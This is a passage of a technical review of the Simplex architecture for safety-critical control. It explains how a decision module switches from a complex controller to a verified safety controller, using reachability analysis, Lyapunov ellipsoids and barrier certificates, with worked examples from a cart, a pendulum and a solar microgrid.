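| Position x (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Stops at, braking now (m) | Stops at, after the worst period (m) | Reachability rule | Ellipse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.45 | continue | continue |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.55 | continue | switch |
| 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.05 | continue | switch |
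| −5 | 9 | 3.1 | 4.95 | continue | switch |
| 5 | 6 | 8.6 | 9.85 | continue | switch |
| 5 | 7 | 9.9 | 11.35 | switch | switch |

The complex controller may run in states covering an area of about 304, or 91 per cent of the recoverable region, compared with 54 per cent under the ellipse rule. Some of the gain comes from the safety controller, which here brakes at full power instead of following a linear rule, and the rest comes from dropping the elliptical shape. With this decision period and these actuator limits, no rule based only on the state can safely allow a larger area, because from every state in G some command leads to an unrecoverable state.

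For a decision period δ, the band between the edge of G and the edge of the recoverable region is 2vδ + 5δ² metres wide. At 6 m/s, that is 1.25 m for a period of 0.1 s and 2.6 m for 0.2 s. If the decision module runs late, the band is too narrow. For example, the rule above lets the cart continue at x = 5 m and 6 m/s, but if the next decision comes after 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, the cart may not stop until 11.2 m.

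*Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems* (Bak, 2013) gives the F-16 as an example of an unstable aircraft whose control system must make adjustments dozens of times a second without fail. Most off-the-shelf computers cannot guarantee this, mainly because processor cores and attached devices compete for the same memory and delay each other unpredictably. Without a firm bound on the delay, the designer has no value of δ to put into the formula. Custom-made hardware avoids the problem but is very expensive, so Bak's dissertation combines a Simplex-based method for keeping machines safe despite buggy control software with ways to limit memory interference on cheap hardware.

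The method can also allow for an inaccurate model. If the engineer knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², v′ in the braking mode can be anything from −5 to −4, and the inner set must include every state from which some value in this range leads off the track. The braking distance becomes v²/8, and the recoverable region shrinks by about 5 per cent, from about 333 to about 317, but the guarantee now covers the weaker brakes.

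### Errors that may only go one way

Most machines have no formula like the braking parabola, so software computes an *over-approximation* of each backward reachable set, which contains the true set and may be larger. The extra states can only make the module switch earlier than necessary. Enlarging the inner set never shrinks the outer one, so if the software over-approximates at both steps, the resulting G contains the true switching set.

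One way to do this is to divide the state space into boxes and find bounds on each derivative over each box. For a pendulum, this means bounding the sine of the angle, which lies between 0.47 and 0.57, for example, when the angle is between 0.5 and 0.6 radians. The designer no longer has to replace the sine with a straight line or keep the pendulum within 0.3 radians of upright.

The software then draws an arrow from a box to its neighbour if the bounds allow the state to cross the face between them. It marks all the boxes that touch the unsafe set, then repeatedly marks every box with an arrow to a marked one until a pass marks nothing new. The computation always reaches this *fixpoint* because the number of boxes is finite. The marked boxes contain every state that the safety controller cannot keep safe. For the outer step, the software uses the derivative bounds to calculate how far the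 state could move in δ seconds under any command.

The boxes and arrows form a *discrete abstraction*, a finite system that represents the continuous one. Every path of the real machine follows some chain of arrows, so if no chain leads from a box to the unsafe set, no real path does either. But some chains match no real path, and these can make the result useless by marking safe boxes as unsafe.

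In any box where the cart is moving right, x′ is positive, so there is an arrow to the next box on the right. A chain of these arrows leads to the end of the track at constant speed, even though the cart is braking. The software therefore marks every box in which the cart is moving right and, by symmetry, every box in which it is moving left, so only a cart at rest counts as recoverable. Smaller boxes do not help, because they have the same arrows.

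The abstraction leaves out time. If the boxes are 1 m/s high, the cart under full braking spends at most 0.2 s at speeds between 3 and 4 m/s, so it moves at most 0.8 m before its speed drops below 3 m/s. The software can apply such limits layer by layer, starting from the lowest speeds. Between 0 and 1 m/s, the cart moves at most 0.2 m before it stops, so it may be lost if it is beyond 9.8 m. Between 1 and 2 m/s, it moves at most 0.4 m before it enters the lower layer, so it may be lost if it is beyond 9.4 m. After ten layers, the computed recoverable region has an area of 312, compared with the exact 333. With layers of 0.1 m/s, the area is 331.

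Here smaller boxes do help, because the error comes only from rounding the speed up within each layer. But splitting every box takes a lot of computation, and most of the splits are unnecessary. Clark and colleagues list *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* as one alternative. The software takes a chain of arrows that ends in the unsafe set and checks whether the real machine could follow it. If it could not, the software refines the abstraction just enough to remove that chain, then searches for another. Clark and colleagues report successes with such techniques for discrete systems and, "to some extent", for real-time ones.

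Software can also follow a single set of states through time instead of dividing up the whole space, but errors then build up with each step. Suppose the true set is a square that rotates about its centre. At each step, the software rotates its current square and encloses the result in a new upright square. Each 45-degree turn makes the sides of the computed square 1.41 times as long, so after eight turns they are 16 times their original length, although the true square is back where it started. Shorter steps make the error worse, and one-degree steps give a factor of about 480 over the same full turn. More flexible shapes than upright boxes reduce this growth, which is called the *wrapping effect*.

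Computing backwards also amplifies errors, because a good safety controller brings nearby trajectories together, and they spread apart when followed back in time. For the cart under u = −0.5x − 0.5v, a small error grows roughly twelvefold over ten seconds of backward computation. The designer can avoid this by simulating forwards from a given state, running CC′ for up to δ seconds and then the safety controller, and checking whether any resulting path enters the unsafe set. With exact computation, both methods give the same G.

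### An off-road vehicle

The first industrial use of the approach was for an off-road vehicle. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, Bak (2009) used model checking, an exhaustive search through all the states of a finite model, to help create the decision logic and then to verify it. The result was verified code in VHDL, a language for describing digital circuits. Implementing the logic in hardware removes large classes of software bugs that could otherwise stop the decision module from working.

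In *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions*, Bak, Greer and Mitra (2010) automated the design of the switching logic. Earlier research had relied on finding a Lyapunov function for the machine's continuous dynamics, but they used discrete abstractions of the hybrid system and a model checker instead. With the agricultural machinery maker John Deere, they produced a decision module for a vehicle and formally verified that it was correct and timely.

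The proof should cover timeliness because a correct decision is useless if it arrives after the period ends, as the late cart showed. The result is also stronger than that of a simulation study, since a model checker covers every path of the abstraction rather than a sample. Like the ellipsoid's guarantee, though, it applies to the vehicle only to the extent that the model describes the vehicle accurately.

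### Undecidable, and hard to store

No algorithm can compute these sets exactly for every hybrid automaton. Clark and colleagues cite a proof that reachability is *undecidable* even for a very simple class whose variables change at only two constant rates. This means that no program can determine in finite time, for every automaton in the class, whether it can reach a given set. Exact methods exist only for narrower classes. Some of these, such as timed automata, whose continuous variables are clocks, restrict the continuous behaviour. Others allow richer equations but restrict how the automaton can change mode.

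This is less serious than it sounds for a Simplex architecture, because a designer can stop the computation at any point and count every undecided state as lost. The machine stays safe, but the module switches in more states than necessary. In the worst case, as with the cart's first set of boxes, the module never lets the complex controller move the machine.

The number of state variables is a bigger obstacle. Dividing each of 11 variables into 100 intervals gives 10²² boxes, as many as there are points in the grid that would take 317 million years to simulate. Bak and colleagues calculated that a day of computing on such a grid allows about 10 values per variable, and a year allows about 17. For an angle, that means one value every 36 degrees with a day of computing and every 20 degrees with a year.

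Boxes cover the gaps between grid points. Simulation also has no clear stopping time, since a cart that has not crashed after a minute might still crash later. A fixpoint covers all future times, but it does not limit the growth in the number of boxes. Some reachability tools avoid dividing up the whole space. Barrier certificates, a later alternative, prove safety without computing reachable states, as *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) explains.

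Even if a designer can compute G, the decision module has to store it and look up the current state once per decision period. Storing one bit per box, again with 100 intervals per variable, takes 12.5 megabytes for the four variables of a pendulum on a cart. For 11 variables it takes more than a billion terabytes, while an ellipsoid in 11 dimensions can be stored as 66 numbers.

More compact descriptions of the set are still large. Bak and colleagues give the example of Flow*, which computes reachable sets for nonlinear systems and describes them with *Taylor models*, polynomials with a bound on the error. For a biological model with nine variables, ten time steps of 0.001 produced 3 megabytes of output. At that rate, one unit of time would produce 300 megabytes. A few linear inequalities would take far less space, and the slides mention this option, citing Bak's 2009 thesis. But the inequalities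 would have to enclose all of G, so wherever its edge curves they would also enclose states in which the complex controller could have continued.

Each decision, however, depends only on whether the current state is in G, so the module doesn't need the whole set. The next design from Bak and colleagues made this check by computation while the machine was running.

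## An ellipsoid as the target of a reachability check at run time (2014–2021)

In 2014 Bak, Taylor Johnson, Caccamo and Sha combined the two methods. In their design, an engineer uses linear matrix inequalities to find an ellipsoid in advance. The decision module lets the complex controller take the machine outside the ellipsoid whenever a short reachability computation at run time shows that the safety controller would bring the state back into it without breaking a constraint on the way.

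### Out of the ellipse and back

The cart at x = 5 m, moving right at 6 m/s, is such a case. It is outside the ellipse, and its linear safety controller, u = −0.5x − 0.5v, commands more than the motor can deliver.

The motor brakes at full power for 0.86 s, until the cart is at 8.32 m and moving at 1.68 m/s. The command then drops below the limit and the cart follows the linear rule. About 1.15 s after braking begins, the cart re-enters the ellipse at 8.60 m, still moving right at 0.3 m/s, and turns round a centimetre further on. From re-entry onward, the Lyapunov argument applies, so the cart stays safe.

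This controller can recover from every state in the exact recoverable region, not only from those in its ellipse. On the curved edge of that region, x + v is never below 10, so the controller brakes at full power along the whole edge and the cart stops exactly at the end of the track. A cart that starts further inside never crosses this path, because two paths under the same controller cannot cross. The ellipse leaves out the other states only because of its shape and the ban on saturation. A computation that follows the cart's actual path has neither restriction.

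### A finite check for an unlimited guarantee

The ideal switching rule requires that the safety controller could keep the machine safe forever, but a computation that follows the machine forward in time has no obvious stopping point. With the ellipsoid as a target, the computation can stop once every state the machine could be in lies inside the ellipsoid, because the machine's safety from then on is already proved.

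The decision module may therefore leave the complex controller in charge for another period δ if it can find some time α for which three conditions hold:

1. Under the complex controller, the machine avoids the unsafe set for the next δ seconds.
2. If the safety controller then takes over, the machine avoids the unsafe set for a further α seconds.
3. At time δ + α, every state that the machine could be in lies inside the ellipsoid.

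The proof is short. Suppose the safety controller takes over at the end of the period after such a decision. The first condition ensures that the machine reaches no unsafe state before δ, and the second ensures the same between δ and δ + α. After that, the machine is inside the ellipsoid, which contains no unsafe states and which the machine never leaves under the safety controller.

The run-time check computes forwards from one state, so the module only has to store the ellipsoid. With the offline method in the previous section, the module had to store the result of a backward computation from the whole unsafe set.

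The module can also use the command that the complex controller has issued, which the offline rules could not do. For example, the offline rules always switched at x = 5 m and 7 m/s, but the module can leave the complex controller in charge there if that controller is about to brake at full power.

### Moving the faces of a box

Existing reachability tools were unsuitable for running inside a control loop. SpaceEx, a popular one, needs at least eight external software libraries, and the time and memory such a program will take are hard to predict. Bak and colleagues wrote their own algorithm based on *face lifting*, a technique Thao Dang and Oded Maler published in 1998. Their implementation uses only the C standard library and allocates no extra memory while it runs.

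The algorithm tracks a box that contains every state the machine could be in. At first the box is just the current state. The engineer supplies a function that takes any box and returns the smallest and largest rate of change of each variable within it. This is much easier than solving the differential equations, and it works for nonlinear ones too. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. For each face of the box, it finds the fastest outward rate of change on that face. It multiplies this by a chosen time step to get the width of a strip that the face might sweep through.
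2. It computes the rates again over each whole strip, since they may be higher there than on the face. If a rate has doubled, or a face that was moving inwards could now move outwards, it rebuilds the strips.
3. It finds the shortest time in which any face could cross its strip, and moves every face for that long at its fastest outward rate.
4. It checks that the states between the old box and the new one break no constraint, then repeats from the first step until it has covered the time δ + α.
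5. It checks whether the final box lies inside the ellipsoid. Testing the corners is enough, because an ellipsoid is convex.
6. If any check has failed, it halves the time step and starts again. It stops when all the checks succeed or when the deadline arrives.

Each pass finishes after a finite number of operations. The rebuilding ends because a rate with an upper bound can double only a finite number of times and a face can turn from inward to outward only once. The third step always covers at least half of the chosen time step.

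In one 0.1 s step of full braking from x = 5 and v = 6, the cart slows from 6 to 5.5 m/s, so the right face of the box moves at 6 m/s and the left face at 5.5 m/s. The new box runs from 5.55 to 5.60 m, and the cart's true position is 5.575 m. With two steps of 0.05 s, the box runs from 5.5625 to 5.5875 m, which is half as wide.

This extra width can decide the outcome. Suppose that, from the same state, the complex controller wants to push right at full power for one period of 0.1 s. The cart could then stop at 9.85 m, so the command is safe, but the first two passes fail to prove it:

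| Time step (s) | Furthest position in the tracked boxes (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.20 | no proof |
| 0.05 | 10.03 | no proof |
| 0.025 | 9.94 | the complex controller may continue |

The module also has to choose α. For the pendulum tests described below, Bak and colleagues ran a quick ordinary simulation to estimate when the state would return to the ellipsoid, and set α to 1.2 times that estimate. If the simulation had not returned within 4 seconds, they counted the state as unrecoverable. An error in this estimate cannot make the module accept an unsafe command, because the proof depends only on the boxes.

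Musau, Hamilton and colleagues later adapted the algorithm to a small racing car in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*.

### Why the horizon has to be short

Smaller time steps do not remove the wrapping effect. Under the linear rule, the gap between two carts that start close together shrinks by about 22 per cent per second on average. But the wrapping effect makes a tracked box that is twice as wide in position (in metres) as in speed (in metres per second) grow by 65 per cent per second, even with infinitely short steps. This hardly matters after one second, but after ten seconds the box is almost 150 times as wide as at the start, although the real carts have nearly converged.

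Boxes alone therefore could not prove that the cart stays safe forever. Bak and colleagues still preferred them to more flexible shapes because boxes are quicker to compute. Boxes work here because the ellipsoid limits how far ahead the algorithm has to look. From pendulum states slightly outside the ellipsoid, the return to it typically took a few hundred milliseconds.

### A late answer

If the deadline arrives before any pass has succeeded, the module switches to the safety controller. This is safe because, at the previous decision, the module proved that the safety controller could take over at the end of the period. A slow processor or an overly wide box can therefore only cause unnecessary switches. This holds only if the machine starts in a state from which the safety controller can recover and each handover happens on time.

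The software can be arranged so that handing control to the safety controller needs no action. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017), the safety controller runs first in every period, and its command goes into the memory that the actuators read. The complex controller runs next and the decision module last. The module overwrites the stored command with the complex controller's command only if it finds the new command safe. If the check never finishes, the safety controller's command stays in place.

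### How much the pendulum gained

Bak and colleagues tested the design on the pendulum that Seto and Sha had used for the ellipsoid method in 1999. Its four state variables are the position and speed of a cart and the angle and rotation rate of a rod balanced on it. The cart must stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s, and the rod must stay within 15 degrees of upright. The motor accepts at most 4.95 volts in either direction.

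In one test state, the cart is 0.1 m left of centre and moving right at 0.85 m/s, with the rod upright and still. This state is well outside the ellipsoid, since zᵀPz is 1.56 and the boundary is at 1. The safety controller's linear rule gives 6.1 volts, which the motor cannot accept. The algorithm nevertheless proved that the state returns to the ellipsoid after 0.73 seconds.

The 2014 abstract by Bak and colleagues gives the overall gain as a usable region "227% larger" than the ellipsoid method's, while the abstract of the 2016 journal version by Bak and colleagues gives it as "over twice as large". The counts in the full journal text, reprinted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), match the later figure. The ellipsoid contains 5,473 of the 50,625 states in a grid of 15 values per variable.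 With 20 milliseconds of computing per state on a laptop, the algorithm proved another 6,753 recoverable, which makes the usable region about 2.2 times as large as the ellipsoid.

The total, 12,226, is 2.23 times the ellipsoid's count. The percentages in the paper are the new total divided by the old one, so "227%" means 2.27 times as large, or 127 per cent larger. The wording of the 2014 abstract is wrong and that of the 2016 one is right. (The text gives 227 per cent for 20 milliseconds, but in the table of results that figure belongs to 40 milliseconds.)

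The comparison covers only the states from which the safety controller can recover. It leaves out the margin that the ellipsoid rule needs for the decision period and the benefit the new design gets from having access to the complex controller's command, so the gain in actual use could be greater.

The sources are less clear about how close this is to the best possible result. The slides and the journal text give a maximum of 247 per cent, estimated by simulation, which would mean that the algorithm found about nine tenths of the recoverable states. But the table lists another 13,541 states that recovered in simulation. Including them raises the maximum to 471 per cent, which would mean that the algorithm found less than half of the recoverable states.

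A possible explanation is that the grid extends beyond the pendulum's limits, for example to 1.25 m and 20 degrees. If it includes its end points, only 19,965 of its states satisfy all the limits, but the table counts 25,767 as recoverable in simulation, so many of those must break a limit from the start. The 247 per cent figure may exclude them. Even if every permitted state were recoverable, the algorithm would have found 61 per cent of them.

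One step in the pendulum program weakens the proof. To bound the rates over a box, the program computes them at the 16 corners and takes the largest and smallest values. This is correct for a linear machine, but it can fail when the motor reaches its limit partway across the box. Suppose the cart is at the centre and moving right at 0.2 m/s, and the rod is not rotating. According to the paper's equations, the rod's angular acceleration is −6.9 rad/s² at an angle of 0.10 radians and −9.8 at 0.25, but −11.6 at 0.19, where the motor reaches its limit. Computing the acceleration only at the ends misses this value, so the program's next box may not contain the true state. An engineer can fix this by bounding the motor's contribution separately, which makes the boxes slightly wider. The problem does not affect the theorem or the cart, whose rates do have their extremes at the corners.

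The comparison is also limited by its model, which uses equations linearised around the upright position. The team counted any state outside the range where these equations are valid as unsafe. They also computed reachable sets for the nonlinear equations, which the algorithm can handle, but did not measure how many states this would add.

### Smaller processors and guaranteed deadlines

A laptop is more powerful than the computers usually used in control systems, so the team moved the program to two smaller processors, which took about two weeks. One was a 1 GHz ARM chip on a BeagleBone Black, a credit-card-sized computer. The other was a 16 MHz, 8-bit AVR microcontroller with 2.5 kilobytes of working memory, on an Arduino board. For each processor, the table shows the number of states the program could prove recoverable, divided by the number proved recoverable with the ellipsoid alone.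 These ratios are calculated from the counts in the Air Force Research Laboratory reprint.

| Computing time (ms) | Laptop | ARM | AVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.09 | 1.41 | not listed |
| 20 | 2.23 | 1.70 | not listed |
| 100 | 2.31 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 2.35 | 2.27 | 1.27 |
| 4500 | 2.36 | 2.32 | 1.57 |

(The AVR figures come from a coarser grid, with 12 values per variable.)

Within the pendulum's control period of 20 milliseconds, the ARM chip adds 70 per cent to the ellipsoid, so the method is practical on modest hardware. The AVR adds nothing even in 100 milliseconds because it needs hundreds of milliseconds just for the initial simulation. It would suit only a machine that changes over seconds. On the laptop, most of the benefit comes in the first few milliseconds, and going from 20 milliseconds to 4.5 seconds raises the ratio by only 0.13.

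An algorithm that improves its answer until it is stopped is poorly suited to many safety-critical systems, because their designers must show that all tasks meet their deadlines. To do this, they need to know each task's *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long it takes on the given hardware. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, derived such a bound for a version of this algorithm. They showed that a single factor sets both the algorithm's precision and the maximum number of times its main loop runs. A program could therefore choose a precision at which the algorithm is certain to finish in the time left before the deadline.

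The smallest bound they obtained was 32.861 milliseconds, on an Infineon XMC4500 microcontroller. This exceeds the pendulum's 20-millisecond decision period, so a system with this chip would need a longer period or a faster version of the program. The figure isn't directly comparable with the times in the table, because those are limits the team set on the computation, while a worst-case bound has to cover the slowest possible run.

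### Restarting the whole computer

In the designs described so far, only the complex controller can fail. But if all three Simplex components run on one computer, a fault in its operating system can stop the safety controller and the decision module as well. Abdi and colleagues deal with this by restarting the entire computer and reloading all its software from read-only memory. Many small control computers can restart quickly enough for the machine they control to stay safe in the meantime.

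A *watchdog* detects the fault. It is a hardware timer that restarts the computer when it runs out. Whenever the safety controller finishes, it records the time in memory that survives a restart. A small monitoring program checks this record and resets the timer only if the safety controller finished on schedule. If the operating system has crashed, nothing resets the timer, and the computer restarts.

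Abdi and colleagues present the ellipsoid and the run-time check as two ways to build the decision module for this design. Their own contribution is a set of scheduling conditions under which the safety controller still meets its deadlines after a restart. The conditions are needed because rerunning interrupted tasks takes processor time. In their example, three tasks take 1, 2 and 4 units of time and repeat every 3, 8 and 22 units. All three normally meet their deadlines, but a restart just before time 10 interrupts them all, and one misses its deadline at time 22 even if the restart itself takes no time.

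The guarantee still holds if a fault stops the safety controller or the decision module from producing output, but not if it changes what they compute or alters sensor readings. Faults also must not occur too close together. An attacker who has taken over the computer can change what the safety controller and the decision module compute at will.

Abdi Taghi Abad (2019), in *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, extends the idea to such attacks. The computer regularly enters a short *secure execution interval*, during which only trusted software runs. In each interval, this software uses the machine's equations and current state to calculate when the next interval must begin so that an attacker with full control could not cause physical damage before then.

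This is the same calculation the decision module makes, except that the decision period is the unknown. If the cart is at rest in the middle of the track, an attacker who applies full power needs 1.41 seconds to bring it to a state from which no braking can save it. At x = 5 m and 6 m/s, the attacker needs only 0.11 seconds. The restart before each secure interval has to fit into the same time, which rules out restarting for fast machines. Abdi Taghi Abad therefore offers a second version that uses a protected area built into some processors, such as ARM's TrustZone, instead of a restart.

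## Barrier certificates as the boundary of the recoverable region (2017–2022)

The 2014 design let the machine leave the ellipsoid but still had to bring it back there, and the ellipsoid came from a linear model. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2017), Yang, Islam and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid with a *barrier certificate*, which also works for nonlinear machines and machines with several modes. Prajna and Jadbabaie had proposed barrier certificates in 2004 as a way to verify hybrid systems.

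### A line that no trajectory crosses

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions under the safety controller:

1. B is positive at every unsafe state.
2. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
3. B never increases along a trajectory.

A machine that starts with B ≤ 0 can never reach a state with B > 0, so it never reaches an unsafe state. Every state with B ≤ 0 is therefore recoverable.

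The ellipsoid fits this definition if B = V − 1. B can also be a higher-degree polynomial, whose zero level set can follow the recoverable region more closely. The definition doesn't require the machine to settle at a safe operating point.

A hybrid automaton has one such function for each mode. At every jump between modes, the new function's value must be at most a fixed non-negative multiple of the old one's, so if the old value was zero or negative, the new one is too.

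For the right-hand end of the cart's track, the following functions work:

- while the cart moves right, B = x + v²/10 − 10
- while it moves left or stands still, B = x − 10

When the cart moves right under full braking, x′ = v and v′ = −5, so B changes at the rate v + (v/5)(−5) = 0. When the cart moves left, B falls. The two formulas for B agree when the cart stops, and both are positive beyond the end of the track. The first is zero on the braking parabola. With mirrored functions for the left-hand end and v² − 100 for the speed limit, the certificates enclose the exact recoverable region, which has an area of 333. The largest ellipse for any linear controller within the motor's limit had an area of about 275. The certificates enclose a larger area with polynomials of the same degree because they allow full braking and a different function in each mode.

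### Finding a certificate with sums of squares

The cart's certificate comes directly from the braking formula, but for most machines software has to search for one. The designer picks the degree of the polynomial B and leaves its coefficients unknown. The conditions on B then require certain polynomials never to be negative, which is very hard to check in general.

*Sum-of-squares programming* uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It requires each polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials. For example,

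x⁴ − 2x²v + 2v² = (x² − v)² + v²,

so the left-hand side cannot be negative. The same polynomial equals mᵀQm, where m = (x², v) and Q has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q has no negative eigenvalues, and finding Q is a linear matrix inequality. The ellipsoid method's solvers can therefore search for certificates too.

The first condition only has to hold at unsafe states. If these are the states where g(z) ≥ 0, the software looks for a second sum of squares, s, that makes

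B − ε − s·g

a sum of squares as well, for some small positive ε. At an unsafe state s·g is not negative, so B is at least ε. For the cart, g = x − 10 and s = 1 work if the designer moves the parabola inwards by ε metres. What remains is v²/10, which is a square.

The matrices grow with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial, but far more slowly than a grid. For ten state variables, Q has 66 rows at degree four and 1,001 rows at degree eight, while a grid with 100 intervals per variable has 10²⁰ boxes.

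The sum-of-squares search can fail even when the machine is safe, because the chosen degree may be too low or because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The method also needs polynomial equations. Ratschan (2017), in *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, builds candidate certificates from simulations, which is possible even when the equations are not polynomial or are unavailable. A solver must still verify each candidate, and that requires equations the solver can handle.

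A neural network can also serve as the certificate. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used an existing method that trains a small network on sampled states, then checks the barrier conditions with an optimisation program. If the check fails, the program supplies a counterexample for further training. Ferreira and Krogh's networks, which estimated stability regions from experiments, had no such check.

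### Reachability for one period only

The 2017 design uses reachability only for the next decision period and relies on the certificate for all time after that. At each decision, the module uses the current state and the complex controller's command, which must stay constant during the period, to compute the states that the machine could pass through. The complex controller may continue if none of these states is unsafe and every possible state at the end of the period lies in the certified region.

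Unlike the 2014 check, this one stops after a single period, so over-approximation errors have little time to grow. Yang and colleagues cite a reachability algorithm that others had run online for a system with 30 variables. If online computation is still too slow, they suggest computing the reachable sets in advance for blocks of states and commands, though this would cause more unnecessary switches.

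Their first test case is a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11. The safety controller repeatedly pumps water in, lets it leak slowly, then opens a valve to drain it faster. The level never settles, so the tank has no stable operating point on which to centre an ellipsoid. The MATLAB toolbox SOSTOOLS found certificates for the three modes in 1.1 seconds. Together they certify every level from 0.04 to 10.97, or 99 per cent of the safe range. The module switches to the safety controller if a command would raise the level to 10.98 by the next decision, even though that is still below the limit of 11.

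This test is small, with only one variable. The second case has two, the position p and speed v of a car that must stop before a stop sign at p = 11.3. The safety controller can accelerate at 1 or brake at 0.5. The toolbox took 1.5 seconds, but it found a certificate only after Yang and colleagues made the safety controller aim for a point 1.3 short of the sign. The same calculation as for the cart gives p + v² − 11.3 as an exact certificate for the braking mode, so the 1.3 gap probably comes from the numerical search rather than from a limit on what certificates can describe.

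Another difficulty was that SOSTOOLS accepts only polynomials whose lowest and highest degrees are even, so Yang and colleagues had to modify some of the staying and switching conditions in both models. Because rounding can also make SOSTOOLS return wrong answers, they checked each certificate with Z3, a program that searches for a state at which a condition fails. The guarantee therefore does not depend on SOSTOOLS. Each check took less than 0.3 seconds.

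### A Taylor bound in place of reachability

BC-Simplex, designed by Damare and colleagues, removes the reachability step. It predicts the certificate's value at the end of the period and subtracts a bound on the prediction error. Its certificate h has the opposite sign to B, so it is positive in the certified region. It may also decrease under the safety controller, as long as the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary.

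A system with one state variable shows how the test works. Let y be the deviation of a voltage from its target, in per cent, with safety limits at ±3. Suppose y′ = u − y and the safety controller sets u = 0, so the deviation decays. Then h = 9 − y² is a certificate, because h rises at the rate 2y² under that controller.

If the complex controller holds its command u for a period δ, Taylor's theorem gives

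h(at the end) = h + δh′ + (δ²/2)h″,

where h and h′ are the values now and h″ is the value at some unknown moment during the period. Let λ be the largest possible size of the last term. The value at the end is then at least h + δh′ − λ, and the complex controller may continue if this is positive.

If δ = 0.1 s, y = 2 and u = 10, then h = 5 and h′ = −2y(u − y) = −32, so the prediction is 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. To find λ, the designer needs a range that y cannot leave during the period, for example −5 to 5. The largest magnitude of h″ in this range is 600, which makes λ = 3. The lower bound is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, so the module switches. The switch is unnecessary, because the deviation would have reached only 2.76.

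A longer Taylor formula gives a tighter bound. Including the current value of h″, which is −96, lowers the prediction to 1.32. The error now depends on the third derivative, and λ drops to 0.25. The lower bound is 1.32 − 0.25 = 1.07, so the complex controller may continue.

The module must also confirm that the state stays within the assumed range, because λ is valid only in that range. Here y can rise by at most 1.5 in one period, so any y below 3.5 passes this check.

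The published proof has a gap for these longer formulas. The test uses the predicted value of h at the end of the period, but h could fall below zero and recover before then. This cannot happen with the shortest formula, because its lower bound is smallest at one end of the period. To close the gap for a longer formula, the module would have to find the polynomial's minimum over the whole period. That would still take little computation, and any dip over a few milliseconds would usually be tiny.

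### A solar inverter under a neural controller

Damare and colleagues tested BC-Simplex on a microgrid, a small power network that can run with or without the main grid. Their microgrid had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery, and ran in RTDS, a power-industry simulator. The voltage from the solar panels' inverter had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts. The safety controller was a droop controller, a standard type that adjusts the voltage in proportion to an error in power. The complex controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning with a large penalty for triggering the switch. The decision period was 3.2 milliseconds.

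Damare and colleagues found the certificates with sum-of-squares methods, starting from a level set of a Lyapunov function and letting it expand into other shapes. To measure how conservative the switch was, they replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch came after 127.4 periods on average, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The voltage at the switch was 0.4921 kilovolts, against a limit of 0.4944. They describe this as only 0.46 per cent below the limit, but measured from the target voltage, the complex controller could use 84 per cent of the permitted rise. In the conference version, they repeated the test with a neural certificate, and the switch came about two periods before the violation instead of three.

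The network outperformed the safety controller. With only the solar panels connected, it brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the safety controller. The switch never acted in these runs, so the protection did not reduce the network's performance.

The researchers then searched for small changes to the network's input that would make it issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 initial states, they found 8, 6 and 5 adversarial states in the three network configurations. All 19 led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did under BC-Simplex. These results are good evidence that the implementation works, but little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who can also falsify the state that the decision module reads.

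The guarantee has two weak points. First, λ was calculated with MATLAB's fmincon function, which searches locally and can miss the true maximum, in which case λ would be too small. Second, the certificate applies to a simplified model of the microgrid, whose voltage differed from the simulator's by up to 0.0014 kilovolts, a tenth of the permitted deviation. The 2022 theorem does not allow for this difference. The extended version of November 2024, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, adds a bound on the model's error and also covers systems with several modes.

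### Cost and conservatism compared with reachability

Yang and colleagues call certificates "computationally cheaper and potentially more accurate" than exploring the state space, but they did not run a reachability tool on the tank or the car, so their measurements don't test the claim. On the cart, reachability with thin layers certified an area of 331 out of 333, so a certificate could add almost nothing. The case for certificates is stronger with ten variables, where a grid is impractical, if a low-degree polynomial fits the region well. The 1.3 units lost on the car show that a certificate can be conservative even with two variables.

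Damare and colleagues likewise call their test "computationally much cheaper" than reachability without reporting decision times. The available figures come from different machines and processors:

| Switching rule | Work per decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ellipsoid | about 20 multiplications for the pendulum | not measured |
| Run-time return to the ellipsoid | boxes tracked until the pendulum returns | 20 ms allowed on a laptop; at best 32.9 ms guaranteed on a microcontroller |
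| Certificate with reachability | boxes or other sets tracked for one period | not measured |
| Certificate with Taylor bound | polynomial of 41 to 92 terms, with derivatives | fits in a 3.2 ms period |

Evaluating a polynomial should be faster than tracking sets, but the slow figures in the second row are for following a pendulum for hundreds of milliseconds, and tracking sets for a single period would take less time. The Taylor bound can also cause more switches, because λ covers the worst state in the whole assumed range, whereas a reachability computation uses bounds near the current state. In the voltage example, λ was 3 with the shortest formula, although the second-order term at the actual state had a magnitude of only 0.48.

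### Returning control to the complex controller

If the module returned control as soon as its test passed, the complex controller would often repeat the command that had triggered the switch, and the two controllers could alternate every few periods. BC-Simplex therefore waits until

h ≥ mδ|h′|,

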